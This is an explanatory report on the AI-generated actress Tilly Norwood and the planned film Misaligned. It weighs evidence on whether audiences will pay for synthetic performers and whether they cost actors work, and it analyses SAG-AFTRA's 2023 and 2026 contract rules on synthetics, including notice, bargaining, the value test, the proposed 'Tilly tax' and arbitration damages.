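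On this evidence, an AI label lowers ratings by a few per cent, at least for writing, which is much less than the polls would suggest. In Bruen and Jeon's study, people who knew beforehand that AI was involved in the dance performance were more likely to think its visuals looked random. But the participants in all these studies had already agreed to look at the work, whereas film audiences must first choose to watch. The 60% of Britons who told YouGov they would be less likely to watch were talking about that choice.

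### What people watch and pay for

The best evidence on whether people act on their dislike comes from a study of another short story. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They let half the readers think that Brown had written it and told the rest that it came from ChatGPT. Halfway through the story, they stopped the readers and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of dull typing each would do for it. The offers were binding, so readers had a reason to answer honestly.

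The readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between a median story and one at the 39th percentile. But both groups were willing to give up about 18 cents on average for the ending, with a difference of a fifth of a cent between them. They also offered to do about the same amount of typing and had spent about as long reading.

More than a third of the participants said they would pay more for human writing. In that group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no clear difference to what people offered to pay. This is a good reason to distrust the polls. It doesn't show that people would buy a cinema ticket as readily, because the readers had already started the story, the sums were tiny and nobody was watching. Abel and Johnson suggest that people might pay extra in public for human work, to show what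 they stand for, and choosing a film with friends is fairly public.

Norwood's record consists mainly of free videos. *Take the Lead*, a music video released on 10 March 2026, had more than 22,000 YouTube views and overwhelmingly negative comments when C21Media published *New Particle6 video starring much-maligned AI actress Tilly Norwood slated by viewers*. Wieduwilt's *Hollywood unions tried to kill her* put the count at about 98,000. The highest count found, in Netflix Junkie's *AI Actor Tilly Norwood Is Back With a Music Video*, is just over 142,000. No reliable count was found for *AI Commissioner*.

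A total of 142,000 free views is a poor result for a character covered by newspapers on several continents. It is also hard to interpret, because YouTube's public counter doesn't show how many people watched to the end or how many came to post insults. The song was about the backlash against Norwood, so it mostly appealed to people who were already following the argument.

Wieduwilt thinks the subject was the problem. He argues that audiences reject "AI manifestos, not AI music", and points to China Styles, an AI act that reached number two on a Billboard chart without advertising that it was AI. But a high chart position can take few sales. In November 2025 an AI country act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country downloads with only about 3,000. Those buyers did pay, though, and nobody has yet had to pay for anything featuring Norwood.

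There is better evidence that a star doesn't have to be a living person. The Japanese virtual singer Hatsune Miku, whose software voice went on sale in 2007, has filled concert halls for years. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer who first appeared in 2016, has 2.3 million followers on Instagram and 3.3 million on TikTok, according to TheWrap. But people write Miku's songs, and a voice actress recorded the sounds that the software rearranges. Miku is computer-generated but draws on plenty of human experience, so her success is consistent with the union's statement.

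Feature films would be a fairer test, but there is almost no evidence from them so far. No reliable box-office figures have surfaced for a film made mainly with generative AI. The critic Richard Crouse told Vennavally-Rao that a handful of AI films had played at festivals and "been met with not a great reaction so far", though this is one person's impression of a specialised audience. He also named two of the summer's hits, *Obsession* and *Backrooms*, as films made with practical effects and no AI. Their success doesn't show how the same audiences would have responded to an AI film. TheWrap listed *Critterz*, an animated feature made with OpenAI's tools for a reported sum of less than $30 million, as a film to watch in 2026. Its characters are animated creatures, so even a hit would be weak evidence that audiences want to watch synthetic humans.

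China's short serial dramas could provide much better data. Viewers watch episodes of a minute or two on their phones, and they often get the first few free and pay to unlock the rest. Sales therefore show whether viewers wanted more after seeing the performers, which no poll can do. Producers have begun making these dramas with AI characters, but dependable figures that separate them from dramas with human casts have not turned up either.

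### Curiosity, disapproval and *Misaligned*

If *Misaligned* reaches an audience, many people will watch it out of curiosity about the controversy. They can satisfy that curiosity in ten minutes and won't need to do so again. High viewing figures for the opening weekend would therefore mostly reflect Norwood's fame, which the union helped increase. Better measures of demand for AI performers would be how many people finish the film, recommend it, and watch another one once Norwood is no longer news.

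An unfavorable poll is just as poor a guide to failure. Respondents haven't seen a trailer, don't know the plot and have no friends who liked the film, and some use the question to express a view about jobs. Among the readers who told Abel and Johnson that they valued human writing more, 64% cited writers' livelihoods as a reason. That opinion is sincere, but people often buy things whose production they disapprove of. A film also doesn't need to appeal to a majority. The 6% of American adults whose interest would rise amount to roughly 14 million people, and a low-budget comedy that sold tickets to half of them would be a hit. Hot Press reported that the writer and director Spyder Dobrofsky posted in July that he didn't think "anyone in the entire world wants to see this", but several million people do if those poll respondents meant what they said.

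The union would be hurt most if software generated Norwood's performance in a film, the publicity said so, and people still paid to watch it, stayed to the end and came back for a second film. The union's claim would be strongest if *Misaligned* had good reviews for its script and a proper release, but viewers gave up on it because they couldn't care about the heroine. A flop with a bad script would prove nothing about AI, and neither would a free release on YouTube, because it wouldn't show whether anyone would pay.

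Even a clear success might not settle the argument, because the union's claim is about work "untethered" from human experience. If van der Velden acts the part and experienced writers supply the jokes, the union can correctly say that the film was tethered to human experience. But its claim would then apply to hardly any film a studio is likely to make.

One film is also a small sample. *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* took about $85 million in 2001 on a budget of about $137 million, and the industry could have concluded that audiences would not accept digital humans. Three years later *The Polar Express*, which had the advantages of a Christmas story and Tom Hanks as its star, took around $300 million even though many critics found its characters eerie.

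A cheaper and better-controlled test would be to make two versions of a scene from the same script, one with a human actress and one with a generated Norwood, show each to a different group, and offer both groups the next scene for a fee. Telling half of each group which version they were watching would separate the effect of the performance from the effect of knowing how it was made. Particle6 spent months on test scenes before it announced the film, so it has the means to do this, but no such comparison from the company or the union has become public.

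## Whether AI performers put actors out of work

Actors could lose work to AI performers even if audiences dislike the technology, because few viewers look closely at background actors, such as the people drinking in a bar scene. SAG-AFTRA warned in 2025 that Norwood would put actors out of work and devalue human artistry, but it did not distinguish between background actors and stars. Whether its warning comes true depends a good deal on which parts producers give to software.

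### Stars, extras and films nobody would have made

When a producer gives a lead to a synthetic performer, one actor loses a large fee. *Misaligned* is an odd example of this, because there is no sign that Particle6 considered casting a woman. But playing an artificial woman is ordinary work for an actress. Alicia Vikander played one in *Ex Machina* (2014) and Scarlett Johansson voiced one in *Her* (2013). If another company had thought of the "Tillyverse", it might have hired an actress for the lead.

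A synthetic star could also keep its parts for longer. Human stars eventually get too old for a part, and they can only be on one set at a time. Richard Lachman, a digital media professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, said in a CBC News story reprinted alongside Ritman's report that AI actors who never age or miss a day of work "will also reduce the opportunities for new actors".

Replacing a crowd affects many more people, but each loses much less. A union extra earned a little over $200 for an eight-hour day in 2025. Richard Attenborough gathered around 300,000 people for the funeral in *Gandhi* (1982), but film-makers have used software to fill out crowds for decades. Peter Jackson filled the battlefields of *The Lord of the Rings* with digital soldiers, most of whom replaced nobody because he could never have hired armies of that size. Generative AI could make digital extras cheap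 enough for a café scene with twelve customers, whom a producer would otherwise have hired.

Public opinion also gives extras less protection. Hannan (2026) notes in *AI & the Film Industry*, an article on a Duke University blog, that the Academy's new rules allow only human performances to compete for acting Oscars. That gives producers of prestige films a reason to cast people in the main roles, but no reason to hire human extras.

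An AI film that nobody would have made with actors doesn't directly take a part from any actor, and it may employ writers and editors. It does compete for viewers' time, so actors could lose work later if people watch less of everything else. The technology commentator Shelly Palmer argued in July that people were conflating two disputes, one about replacing working actors and one about whether *Misaligned* should exist. He wanted the film made before anyone judged it.

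### How much work actors have

Acting was insecure work long before Tilly Norwood. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median wage for actors at $29.05 an hour in May 2025, but most jobs last between a day and a few months, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to what an actor earns in a year. The bureau expects little or no change in the number of acting jobs between 2025 and 2035, but its figures include jobs in theatres and theme parks, which Norwood does not threaten.

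Film work in Los Angeles has fallen sharply. FilmLA, the region's film permit office, counts "shoot days", each of which is one crew's permission to film on location within a 24-hour period. Its *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* reports 19,694 shoot days in 2025, down 16.1% from 2024. The first half of 2026 had 8% fewer than the first half of 2025. FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026) gives 5,121 for the first quarter, and its *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) gives 4,711 for the second.

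The timing makes AI an unlikely main cause of the decline. The biggest drop came in 2023, the year of the writers' and actors' strikes, when the annual count fell from about 36,800 shoot days to about 24,900. At the time, no video generator could produce a convincing person who moved and talked. Hannan reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, but that period also begins before such tools existed.

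Other causes explain actors' loss of work better than AI performers do. The World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (2026), which is hostile to both the studios and the union's leaders, blames studios that stopped competing to fill their streaming services and began cutting costs and paying down debt. It says the merged Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery has more than $80 billion of debt and has already laid off over 2,000 people.

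Filming has also moved to places that offer producers tax breaks. SAG-AFTRA (2026) reported in its members' magazine that it had asked the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, to support federal tax incentives that would bring "runaway production" home. Delegates passed the resolution unanimously in June. California has already expanded its own tax credit. According to the Governor of California's *Film industry and labor leaders celebrate Governor Newsom’s expanded California Film* (2026), shoot days for feature films rose by more than 52% in a year after the expansion. The governor has an interest in attributing the rise to his policy, and filming of all kinds still fell by 3.3% in the same quarter. But if a tax break can bring films back, at least that part of the work left because filming cost less elsewhere, not because software replaced it.

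These figures would not include some of the losses the union fears. Filming four actors in front of a generated crowd takes as many shoot days as filming them with hired extras. AI can also shorten a shoot, because producers can generate establishing shots and cutaways for what Pierrepont calls "pennies on the dollar". That would reduce the count, but so would a film moving to Canada, so a drop alone would not show that AI was the cause.

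### Health insurance and Sean Astin's speech

Many actors feel the shortage of work most when they lose their health insurance. To qualify for the union's plan in 2026, a member needs $28,090 in earnings from union jobs or 108 days of eligible work, according to Inquisitr's *SAG-AFTRA board creates universal healthcare task force* (2026). An actor paid the median wage would have to work about 970 hours, or 24 full-time weeks, to earn $28,090. Union films pay higher day rates than that, but few actors get enough days of work to qualify. In late October the actor Cheyenne Jackson started an Instagram campaign called "One Job Away" for performers who had narrowly missed the threshold.

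The World Socialist Web Site cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that about 14% of the union's 160,000 members qualify, which would be some 22,000 people. Union representatives gave much the same figure during the 2023 strike. An undated Newsday profile of the union's president, Sean Astin, says that the "vast majority" of acting members fell short when the threshold was about $27,000. The membership includes many people who rarely perform. The figure shows how little most members earn from union work, but it doesn't show that AI has reduced their earnings.

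The union has also removed thousands of members for unpaid dues since 1 November 2026. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA's health insurance situation so rough now* (2026) explains that the union had suspended these expulsions for six years because of COVID and the strike. The total therefore includes people who stopped paying years ago and doesn't show how many careers ended this autumn.

Astin spoke to members about this at a union meeting on the weekend of 24 October. *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026) reports that he told them "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch". He also promised to use the union's leverage so that working performers "have a place in whatever this industry becomes". In the first remark, he blames a lack of production and viewers. The second may allude to AI but doesn't mention it. Astin may have been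 more explicit elsewhere in the speech, but these remarks don't support a claim that members lost their insurance because of AI.

In November Astin announced a task force to campaign for universal healthcare. Patton (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Launches Universal Healthcare Group to Lobby for Affordable Member Plans*, quotes him as blaming "a broken healthcare system". He did link AI to employment in an earlier interview with the Associated Press, recalling that before the 2023 negotiations members expected that AI was coming and "it could cost jobs". That is a fair description of a risk, and more cautious than the union's statement on Norwood.

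### Savings and substitutions

Kevin O'Leary, the investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, made the best-known claim about savings in October 2025, while promoting his acting debut in *Marty Supreme*. He said that AI extras could have saved the film millions of dollars. He described scenes with as many as 150 extras, and suggested that the director could have spent $35 million instead of $90 million and made two films.

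O'Leary had no role in the film's accounts, and his figures are inconsistent. At about $220 each, 150 union extras cost $33,000 for a basic day, or about $1.7 million if they worked every day of a 50-day shoot. Overtime, costumes and meals could raise that to several million, so a saving of "millions" is plausible, but $55 million would be plausible only if software also replaced much of the cast and crew.

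His more interesting suggestion is that the savings could pay for a second film. Suppose a film with 20 speaking parts replaces its 150 extras with generated ones, and the savings pay for another film with 20 speaking parts and no crowd. Actors would gain 20 speaking parts and lose 150 small jobs. Speaking parts pay better and do more for a career, so some actors would welcome the exchange. But producers don't have to spend the savings on another film.

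The clearest cases of AI figures doing work that people might have done come from outside feature films. In June 2025, during the NBA Finals, the betting company Kalshi ran a television advertisement with a cast generated in Veo 3. The advertisement's maker, PJ Accetturo, said it cost about $2,000, a saving of 95% compared with a conventional advertisement. He sells this kind of work, so he had a reason to overstate the saving. Kalshi might also not have paid twenty times as much for a version with actors, in which case fewer people lost work than there were figures on screen.

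A month earlier, SAG-AFTRA had filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over the video game *Fortnite*, in which an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice let Darth Vader talk to players. Jones's family had agreed to the copy. The union complained on behalf of the actors who used to imitate Jones in games. The voice was a digital replica, not a synthetic performer like Norwood, but it threatened the work of actors who were easy to identify.

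Extras who were never hired are much harder to identify, because producers have no reason to announce that they didn't hire someone. As of May 2026, synthetic performers were still hypothetical at the studios whose staff spoke to TheWrap.

A producer who uses AI performers might save on more than wages. Pierrepont lists insurance, travel and scheduling conflicts, and Hannan adds injuries, quarrels on set and scandals that hurt a film after its release. Neither estimates the size of these savings. Pierrepont also notes that a studio could lose money through boycotts and union disputes. The union tried to eliminate the saving on wages by proposing a payment known as the "Tilly tax", which Swezey (2026) covers in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*. Its 2026 contract instead allows synthetic performers only where they bring "significant additional value", according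 to OnLabor (2026).

### Whether AI devalues acting

AI performers can push down an actor's pay even if the producer never uses one. If a generated barman would be good enough, an actor who wants the part has less room to ask for more money. Famous actors have less to fear, because audiences come to see them. Cheap AI performers could therefore widen the pay gap between stars and other actors, even if stars' pay stayed the same.

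The union also meant that AI lowers respect for the art. Brodesser-Akner had a similar worry about the audience. She wrote that nobody could put Norwood in *Citizen Kane*, but that a producer could put her in a streaming show "built to be half-watched" by people looking at their phones. If she is right, software can take over parts without matching good actors, because it only has to be adequate for shows that nobody watches closely. Those shows have long given actors steady work, and the executives who commission them had lowered their standards before Norwood appeared.

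### Whose work Particle6 needs

Van der Velden responds that good AI film-making takes a great deal of human skill and time. "That's not a limitation of the technology," she said when she announced *Misaligned*. "That's the point." Her company's record supports her claim about how much human work is involved. The two-minute sketch took her about a month, and 18 people worked on the music video.

But the long list of jobs she promised in her announcement included none for actors, so it doesn't address the union's complaint, which was about performers. She also said that the film-makers who thrive will be those who bring "decades of storytelling instinct" to the new tools, which is much less encouraging for young actors than for experienced directors.

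It also doesn't cover most of a film crew. Hannan notes that a production can employ hundreds of people in camera work, sound, costume, lighting and logistics. A scene made entirely in software needs no electricians or drivers. Some of those people could retrain, as Particle6's staff did, but a team of 18 doesn't have enough jobs for a crew of 200.

Particle6's method has a place for performers when someone acts as Norwood and software replaces that person's appearance with hers. This could help actors whom casting directors reject for their age or looks, because the audience never sees them. But the same technique would let one versatile actor play half the cast, and so far van der Velden has acted the part herself. Her new producer, Laura Hafes, has hinted that the company's hybrid films will use other actors, but Particle6 has not said how many it will hire for *Misaligned*.

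The need for human labour may also shrink. Much of that labour goes into writing prompts, rejecting bad results and repairing the rest, and better software would reduce all three. Van der Velden can choose to keep employing skilled people because she thinks they make better films, but a competitor who only wants an acceptable film at the lowest price doesn't have that reason to employ them.

### Where actors learn

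Lachman is also concerned about how actors will learn their craft. He told CBC News that big-name actors tend to learn it in independent and low-budget projects, which AI could take over most easily. Producers with little money have the most to gain from a free cast, and they usually have no star whose name sells the film. The damage would take years to show, because today's leading actors have already trained.

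Even the smallest jobs on a set teach actors something. The Los Angeles Times' *Dear SAG-AFTRA, don't feel pressure to make a deal* (2023), a column from the last strike, called background work "an instant tutorial" in how professionals behave on a set. The work can also help newcomers qualify for union membership, and many actors live on it while they audition for bigger parts. But extras learn more about how a set works than about how to act. To learn acting, they need lines and someone to say them to, so losing small speaking parts would probably harm training more than losing crowd work.

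Lachman also sees "a lot of promise" in AI for independent film-makers who lack the money or experience to shoot traditionally. The two views are compatible. A director who could never have afforded a cast takes no work from actors by generating one, and may hire people for the next film if the first does well. But if the director would otherwise have filmed six unknown actors in a borrowed flat, using AI deprives them of the experience that Lachman wants to protect. Either director might say the film was impossible without AI, so that claim alone doesn't establish whether actors lost work.

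Some people in independent film don't want the bargain. The producer and director Matthew Nevin told Pierrepont that independent film "depends on authenticity", which he thinks still comes from people. Lachman expects two kinds of film-making to coexist, one that relies heavily on AI and one that limits it to technical work such as effects and colour correction. Young actors could keep learning in the second kind, if enough of those films are cheap enough for producers to risk casting them. They can also learn on stage, but stage wages don't count towards the $28,090.

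## What union contracts require before a synthetic is used

SAG-AFTRA can make a studio that has signed its contract explain why it wants a synthetic, and may be able to make the studio pay, but it cannot order a studio to cast a human. According to the British trade magazine Broadcast, the union's 2025 statement on Norwood ended by reminding signatory producers that they must notify the union and bargain with it "whenever a synthetic performer is going to be used".

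Under the contract then in force, a producer had to give notice only if the synthetic replaced a performer whom the producer would otherwise have hired, on the union's terms, to play a human. Saying that notice was required "whenever" a synthetic was used therefore overstated the rule.

Giving notice means telling the union about the plan, and bargaining means meeting to try to agree on terms. American labour law requires both sides to bargain in good faith, with a real intention of reaching a deal, but neither has to accept the other's proposals. A producer could therefore give notice, hear the union's requests, refuse them and, once the talks had genuinely failed, use the synthetic anyway.

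### The clause from the 2023 strike

The union got this rule by striking for 118 days in 2023, from 14 July to 8 November. AI was among the main disputes, and TheWrap blames the deadlock over it on studios' reluctance to write rules for technology they have not yet used. In the most bitter exchange, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans forever, which the studios denied.

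Until members had voted on the deal, the strike was only suspended, and SAG-AFTRA (2023) told them that its negotiators still had the power to resume it.

SAG-AFTRA's memorandum with the studios contains the full clause on synthetics, which gave the union the right to receive notice and to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Consideration is a legal term for whatever one side gives the other in return, such as money or a promise to cast a union member in another part. SAG-AFTRA told members in an April 2024 bulletin that the term is broader than pay. The words "if any" helped the studios, because a producer could cite them to argue that it owed nothing.

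The clause set no price for using a synthetic, did not require a producer to show a reason for using one, and set no deadline for giving notice. If a producer broke the rule, the union could take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides have agreed to obey. The arbitrator could only award money, not stop the film.

The bulletin made the rule sound stronger than it was by discussing what would happen "if the union grants consent". The contract gave the union no right to refuse. Union staff knew of no widespread plan to use synthetics at that point, and planned to wait for a notice before working out what to ask for. No such notice had become public by September 2025, so the union may never have had to enforce the rule it was warning producers about.

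Producers may not have had to give even notice before using generated extras. The clause covers a synthetic that takes the place of a "performer", and the memorandum uses a different term, "background actor", for people in the crowd. The memorandum also forbids studios to use digital replicas to avoid hiring the extras whom the contract covers for a scene, but that rule concerns copies of real people. A studio could argue that a café full of invented customers falls outside both rules. The union would presumably answer that even a part as small as a café customer is a human role.

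The 2023 contract gave the union a way to hear about studios' plans early. At the union's request, each studio had to meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the studio's current and planned uses of generative AI.

### Advertisements and video games

The union next bargained over synthetics in advertising, reaching a deal in April 2025 with the Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates for advertisers and their agencies. Among the gains, SAG-AFTRA (2025) listed provisions that "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". The 2023 clause had only required a producer to talk to the union, whereas this deal aimed to remove the main reason for replacing an actor. It came three months before Tilly Norwood appeared in public, so the idea behind the "Tilly tax" predates the character.

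The union's summary of the deal includes that aim but doesn't specify what an advertiser has to pay for a synthetic. According to the summary, an advertiser who generates a performance from an actor's digital replica owes one and a half times the session fee, on top of the usual payments for running the advertisement. The replica therefore costs more than the actor would for a single session, so an advertiser has little reason to use it unless the actor is unavailable or the job would otherwise take several sessions.

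Advertisers could hardly have called synthetics hypothetical, since Kalshi's commercial with a generated cast ran within two months of the deal.

In March 2025, while video-game performers were on strike, mainly over AI, SAG-AFTRA (2025) published a comparison of the two sides' positions. One disagreement was over older recordings. The union wanted its protections to cover every new use of a replica or of generative AI, no matter when the actor had recorded the original performance. The companies wanted the rules to cover only work recorded after the agreement took effect. Game companies hold years of recorded dialogue, so under their proposal they could have built new voices from old recordings without following the new rules.

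During the strike, the union signed more than 195 games to separate agreements with producers who accepted its terms. It suspended the strike in June 2025, after almost 11 months, and members ratified a contract with the larger companies the next month. The lawyers Smizer and Thomas (2026) announced in January that the full text was available, in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The dispute was more about copies of real actors than about synthetics, but it showed the film studios that performers would strike over AI for nearly three times as long as they had in 2023.

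### The Tilly tax

Before the union's film and television talks began in February 2026, people in Hollywood expected it to propose something like the advertising rule. A producer that used a synthetic would pay into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the same part. This payment, which people called the "Tilly tax", would cancel the savings on wages, so the producer would choose a synthetic only if it had some other advantage.

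American musicians won something similar in the 1940s. Recorded music was replacing live bands, and in 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records. The record companies eventually agreed to give musicians a share of the money from records, by paying a royalty on each one into a fund that hired musicians to give free concerts.

The studios refused the Tilly tax. Two people at studios told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. By itself this is a weak reason, since the tax would cost nothing to a studio that never used synthetics, and such a studio could have agreed to it in return for a concession. The refusal makes more sense if the studios wanted to keep the option of using synthetics, or if they feared that once actors had won a payment for work done by software, writers and directors might ask for one too.

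The tax would also have been hard to calculate for larger parts. An actor in a minor part would have earned the union minimum, but a lead could have earned anything from that minimum to many millions. A producer who never approached an actor would have no offer or contract to base the figure on.

### What the studios accepted instead

The studios bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Its talks with the actors began on 9 February, stopped on 15 March, resumed on 27 April and ended in a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The studios bargained with the writers during the break.

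The contract keeps the duty to give notice and bargain. A summary from the Association of Talent Agents lists what it adds:

- A principle "strongly favoring human performances". The studios agree that human performers will continue to do the work that the contract covers.
- A value test. The studios "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role that a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.
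- A comparison with digital replicas. A studio has to show that the synthetic adds significant value over what a replica could do, so it is not enough to beat a live actor.
- A "strict notice and bargaining schedule", where the 2023 clause had no timetable.
- Arbitration in which the damages may exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

The principle of favouring human performance has little force on its own, because a studio could follow it overall and still use several synthetics. The value test changes much more, because a producer now has to demonstrate a reason for using a synthetic. Under the 2023 contract, the producer had to talk to the union but didn't need a reason.

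The union may go to arbitration if a producer violates "any of the foregoing", which includes the test's statement of intent. A studio would therefore struggle to argue that it had merely changed its mind. The wording is still odd, because "do not intend" describes a plan, which can change. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) also places the sentence in a memorandum of understanding, which sounds softer than an ordinary contract term.

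Crabtree-Ireland explained to TheWrap why the union wanted the comparison with replicas. Producers often justify synthetics by saying a scene would be physically impossible or too dangerous for a person, even a stunt performer. But a digital replica can also be shown falling off a building without putting anyone at risk. In such cases the union will ask why the producer can't use a replica, which the producer would have to pay for and get an actor's consent to use.

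People familiar with the talks told TheWrap that neither side defined "significant additional value". The two sides may have left it vague on purpose. Negotiators who cannot agree on a definition sometimes choose a phrase that each side expects an arbitrator to interpret in its favor later.

### A ten-day role in dollars

Suppose a signatory studio is planning a thriller for early 2027 and wants a synthetic to play a hotel's night porter, a part that would take an actor ten days. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) give a minimum of $1,283 a day for a performer hired by the day, from July 2026 to June 2027. The studio would also have to pay 22% of the wage into the union's pension and health plans, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026).

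| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage saved (10 × $1,283) | $12,830 |
| Pension and health contributions saved (22%) | $2,823 |
| Total saved | $15,653 |
| Tilly tax, if the studios had accepted it | $12,830 |
| Damages in arbitration | No fixed amount |

The real saving could be smaller or larger. A studio that needed an actor for ten days would probably hire by the week, at a minimum of $4,456, so two five-day weeks would cost $8,912 before contributions. But the actor would also earn residuals when the film was shown again, and a well-known actor would charge far more than the minimum.

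The studio also has to pay somebody to make the porter. If that takes as much work as Norwood's videos did, generating ten days' worth of scenes could easily cost more than $15,653. For a small part at the union minimum, saving the wage is still a poor reason by itself to use a synthetic. It will become a better reason if the software needs less human help, and it may already be a good one for a part that would otherwise go to an expensive actor.

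The Tilly tax would have cost the studio $12,830, the same as the wage it saved. The studio would still have kept anything it saved on hotels, costumes and overtime, as well as the $2,823 in contributions unless the tax covered those too. The tax would have made a synthetic cost about as much as an actor, without penalising the studio for using the synthetic. The studio would also have known the price in advance.

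Arbitration gives the studio no such figure. An arbitrator normally tries to make up for a loss, and the obvious loss here is the actor's wage. If damages stopped there, they would hardly deter anyone, since a studio that was certain to lose would pay only what the actor would have cost anyway. With any chance of winning, it would expect to come out ahead. Leaving aside legal fees and the cost of making the porter, breaking the rule pays as long as

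S > p × D

where S is the total saving, p is the chance of losing in arbitration and D is the award. If D can't exceed the wage, this is always true. The 2026 contract removes that ceiling. A studio that puts its chance of losing at one in two would need to fear an award of more than $31,305 before the expected cost exceeded the saving. At one in four, the figure is about $62,610.

No case about a synthetic has become public, so it is unclear whether an arbitrator would award that much. Under the contract, damages will only "not necessarily be limited to" the human's pay, so the arbitrator could still award that amount or less.

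The studio may be able to spend less by using a digital replica that an actor has already had made, an option the union has encouraged. If the day-rate minimum for such a replica covers the whole part rather than each of the ten days, the studio could create the porter from a willing actor's replica for $1,283 plus $282 in contributions. That is a tenth of the cost of hiring him, though he could refuse or ask for more, and he would earn residuals. The contract steers studios from synthetics to replicas, which protects an actor's right to refuse and some of his pay but doesn't necessarily preserve the ten days of work.

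### From notice to arbitration

Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, so if filming starts on 1 March, the studio should give notice by the end of January.

Before it does, its lawyers have to check that the porter meets the contract's definition of a synthetic, which he does as long as software generates his voice.

The studio then notifies the union, and the two sides meet. The studio has to explain what the synthetic porter would add. If it says the director wants to rewrite the porter's lines after filming, the union would reply that an actor's replica could speak the new lines too, with the actor's consent. The studio might add that it plans sequels and wants the porter to look the same in ten years, but a replica doesn't age either.

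The studio could also argue that saving money on the porter would add value to the film by paying for better effects. The agents' summary doesn't rule this out. But if savings counted, every synthetic that cost less than an actor would pass, and the test would exclude almost nothing a studio wanted to do. An arbitrator would more likely look for something audiences could see or hear.

If the studio and the union agree, the studio pays what it promised, or perhaps casts a union member in another part, and goes ahead. Otherwise it can hire an actor, or use the synthetic porter and defend the decision in arbitration. TheWrap says arbitration follows when the talks fail, while the Association of Talent Agents ties it to a violation of the contract. On the second reading, which is closer to the contract's wording, a studio that gave notice, bargained properly and met the value test would owe no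 damages, even if the union had objected throughout.

The studio has booked soundstages, locations and other people's time, so if a late notice holds up a full crew for even one day, the loss could exceed the $15,653 it hoped to save by not hiring the actor. A studio that plans ahead can avoid most of this by bargaining while it builds the sets. The month-long timetable is hardest on a producer who decides late, for instance because an actor has fallen ill the week before filming.

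The requirement to negotiate is also a greater burden for small parts, since the talks take about as long for a porter as for a lead. An extra earns $231 a day under the new contract. No studio would spend a month negotiating to save that amount, though it might to replace a crowd of extras, if the rule covers them.

Arbitration in other American workplaces often takes much longer than a month. If a case continued past the film's release, the studio would get to use its synthetic before learning the price.

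### Whether uncertainty deters studios

The union sees the rule's vagueness as an advantage. Crabtree-Ireland told members who feel unsure about AI that companies probably feel unsure too, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". If a studio uses a synthetic, an arbitrator could decide that the synthetic added too little value, and the studio can't know beforehand what that ruling would cost. RedShark News (2026) reported that union leaders expect the value test and arbitration together to limit synthetics to a few edge cases.

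This is plausible for the first few years. Studios like to know what a film will cost before they approve it, and a claim of unknown size is hard to budget for. But the union is just as uncertain. A studio could choose a sympathetic first case, such as a part that no replica could play, and win a favorable reading of "significant additional value". Arbitrators do not have to follow one another's decisions, but other studios would cite that one in every later dispute. The first award will probably do more to define the phrase than the contract does, and uncertainty will then deter studios less.

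*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some people in the union have warned that studios will face little constraint. They can point out that the contract doesn't ban synthetics from any kind of role, even a lead. Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* (2026) quotes a report that some actors will regard anything short of an outright ban as a failure. TheWrap thinks no union could have negotiated a ban, and the studios' refusal to accept even a payment suggests that TheWrap is right.

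Employers' lawyers also seem to see the rule mainly as procedural. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes the deal for employers. It mentions "a bargaining process" for synthetics in human roles but not the value test. The briefing is short, but a studio executive who read only that would learn that the studio must bargain but not that it needs a good reason to use a synthetic.

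The critics' best argument is about the contract's length. It lasts until 30 June 2030, a year longer than usual, and the union can't strike over synthetics before then. The studios asked for the extra year for stability. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only once the employers had made it worthwhile for members. But during the last contract, which ran for less than three years, video generators went from making short, silent clips to making figures that talk, like Norwood. If studios start using synthetics widely in 2027, the union will have to rely on arbitration for three years.

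Even a strike might be less effective than it was in 2023. The new contract bars studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike for work that requires the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do. The agents' summary lists no similar ban for synthetics, which have no actor who could refuse.

Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, was more hopeful. She told TheWrap that the process lets the two sides discuss real projects as the technology develops, and helps them prepare for more concrete rules in the next contract if they prove necessary. This depends on studios giving notice. If synthetics remain hypothetical, the two sides will have no more experience with them when they negotiate again in 2030 than they had in 2026.

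### The vote, cartoons and very short dramas

Members approved the contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% in favour (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). Turnout was 19.25%, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted yes. In 2023, about 78% approved the previous contract on a turnout of 38%, and many of its opponents objected to its AI terms.

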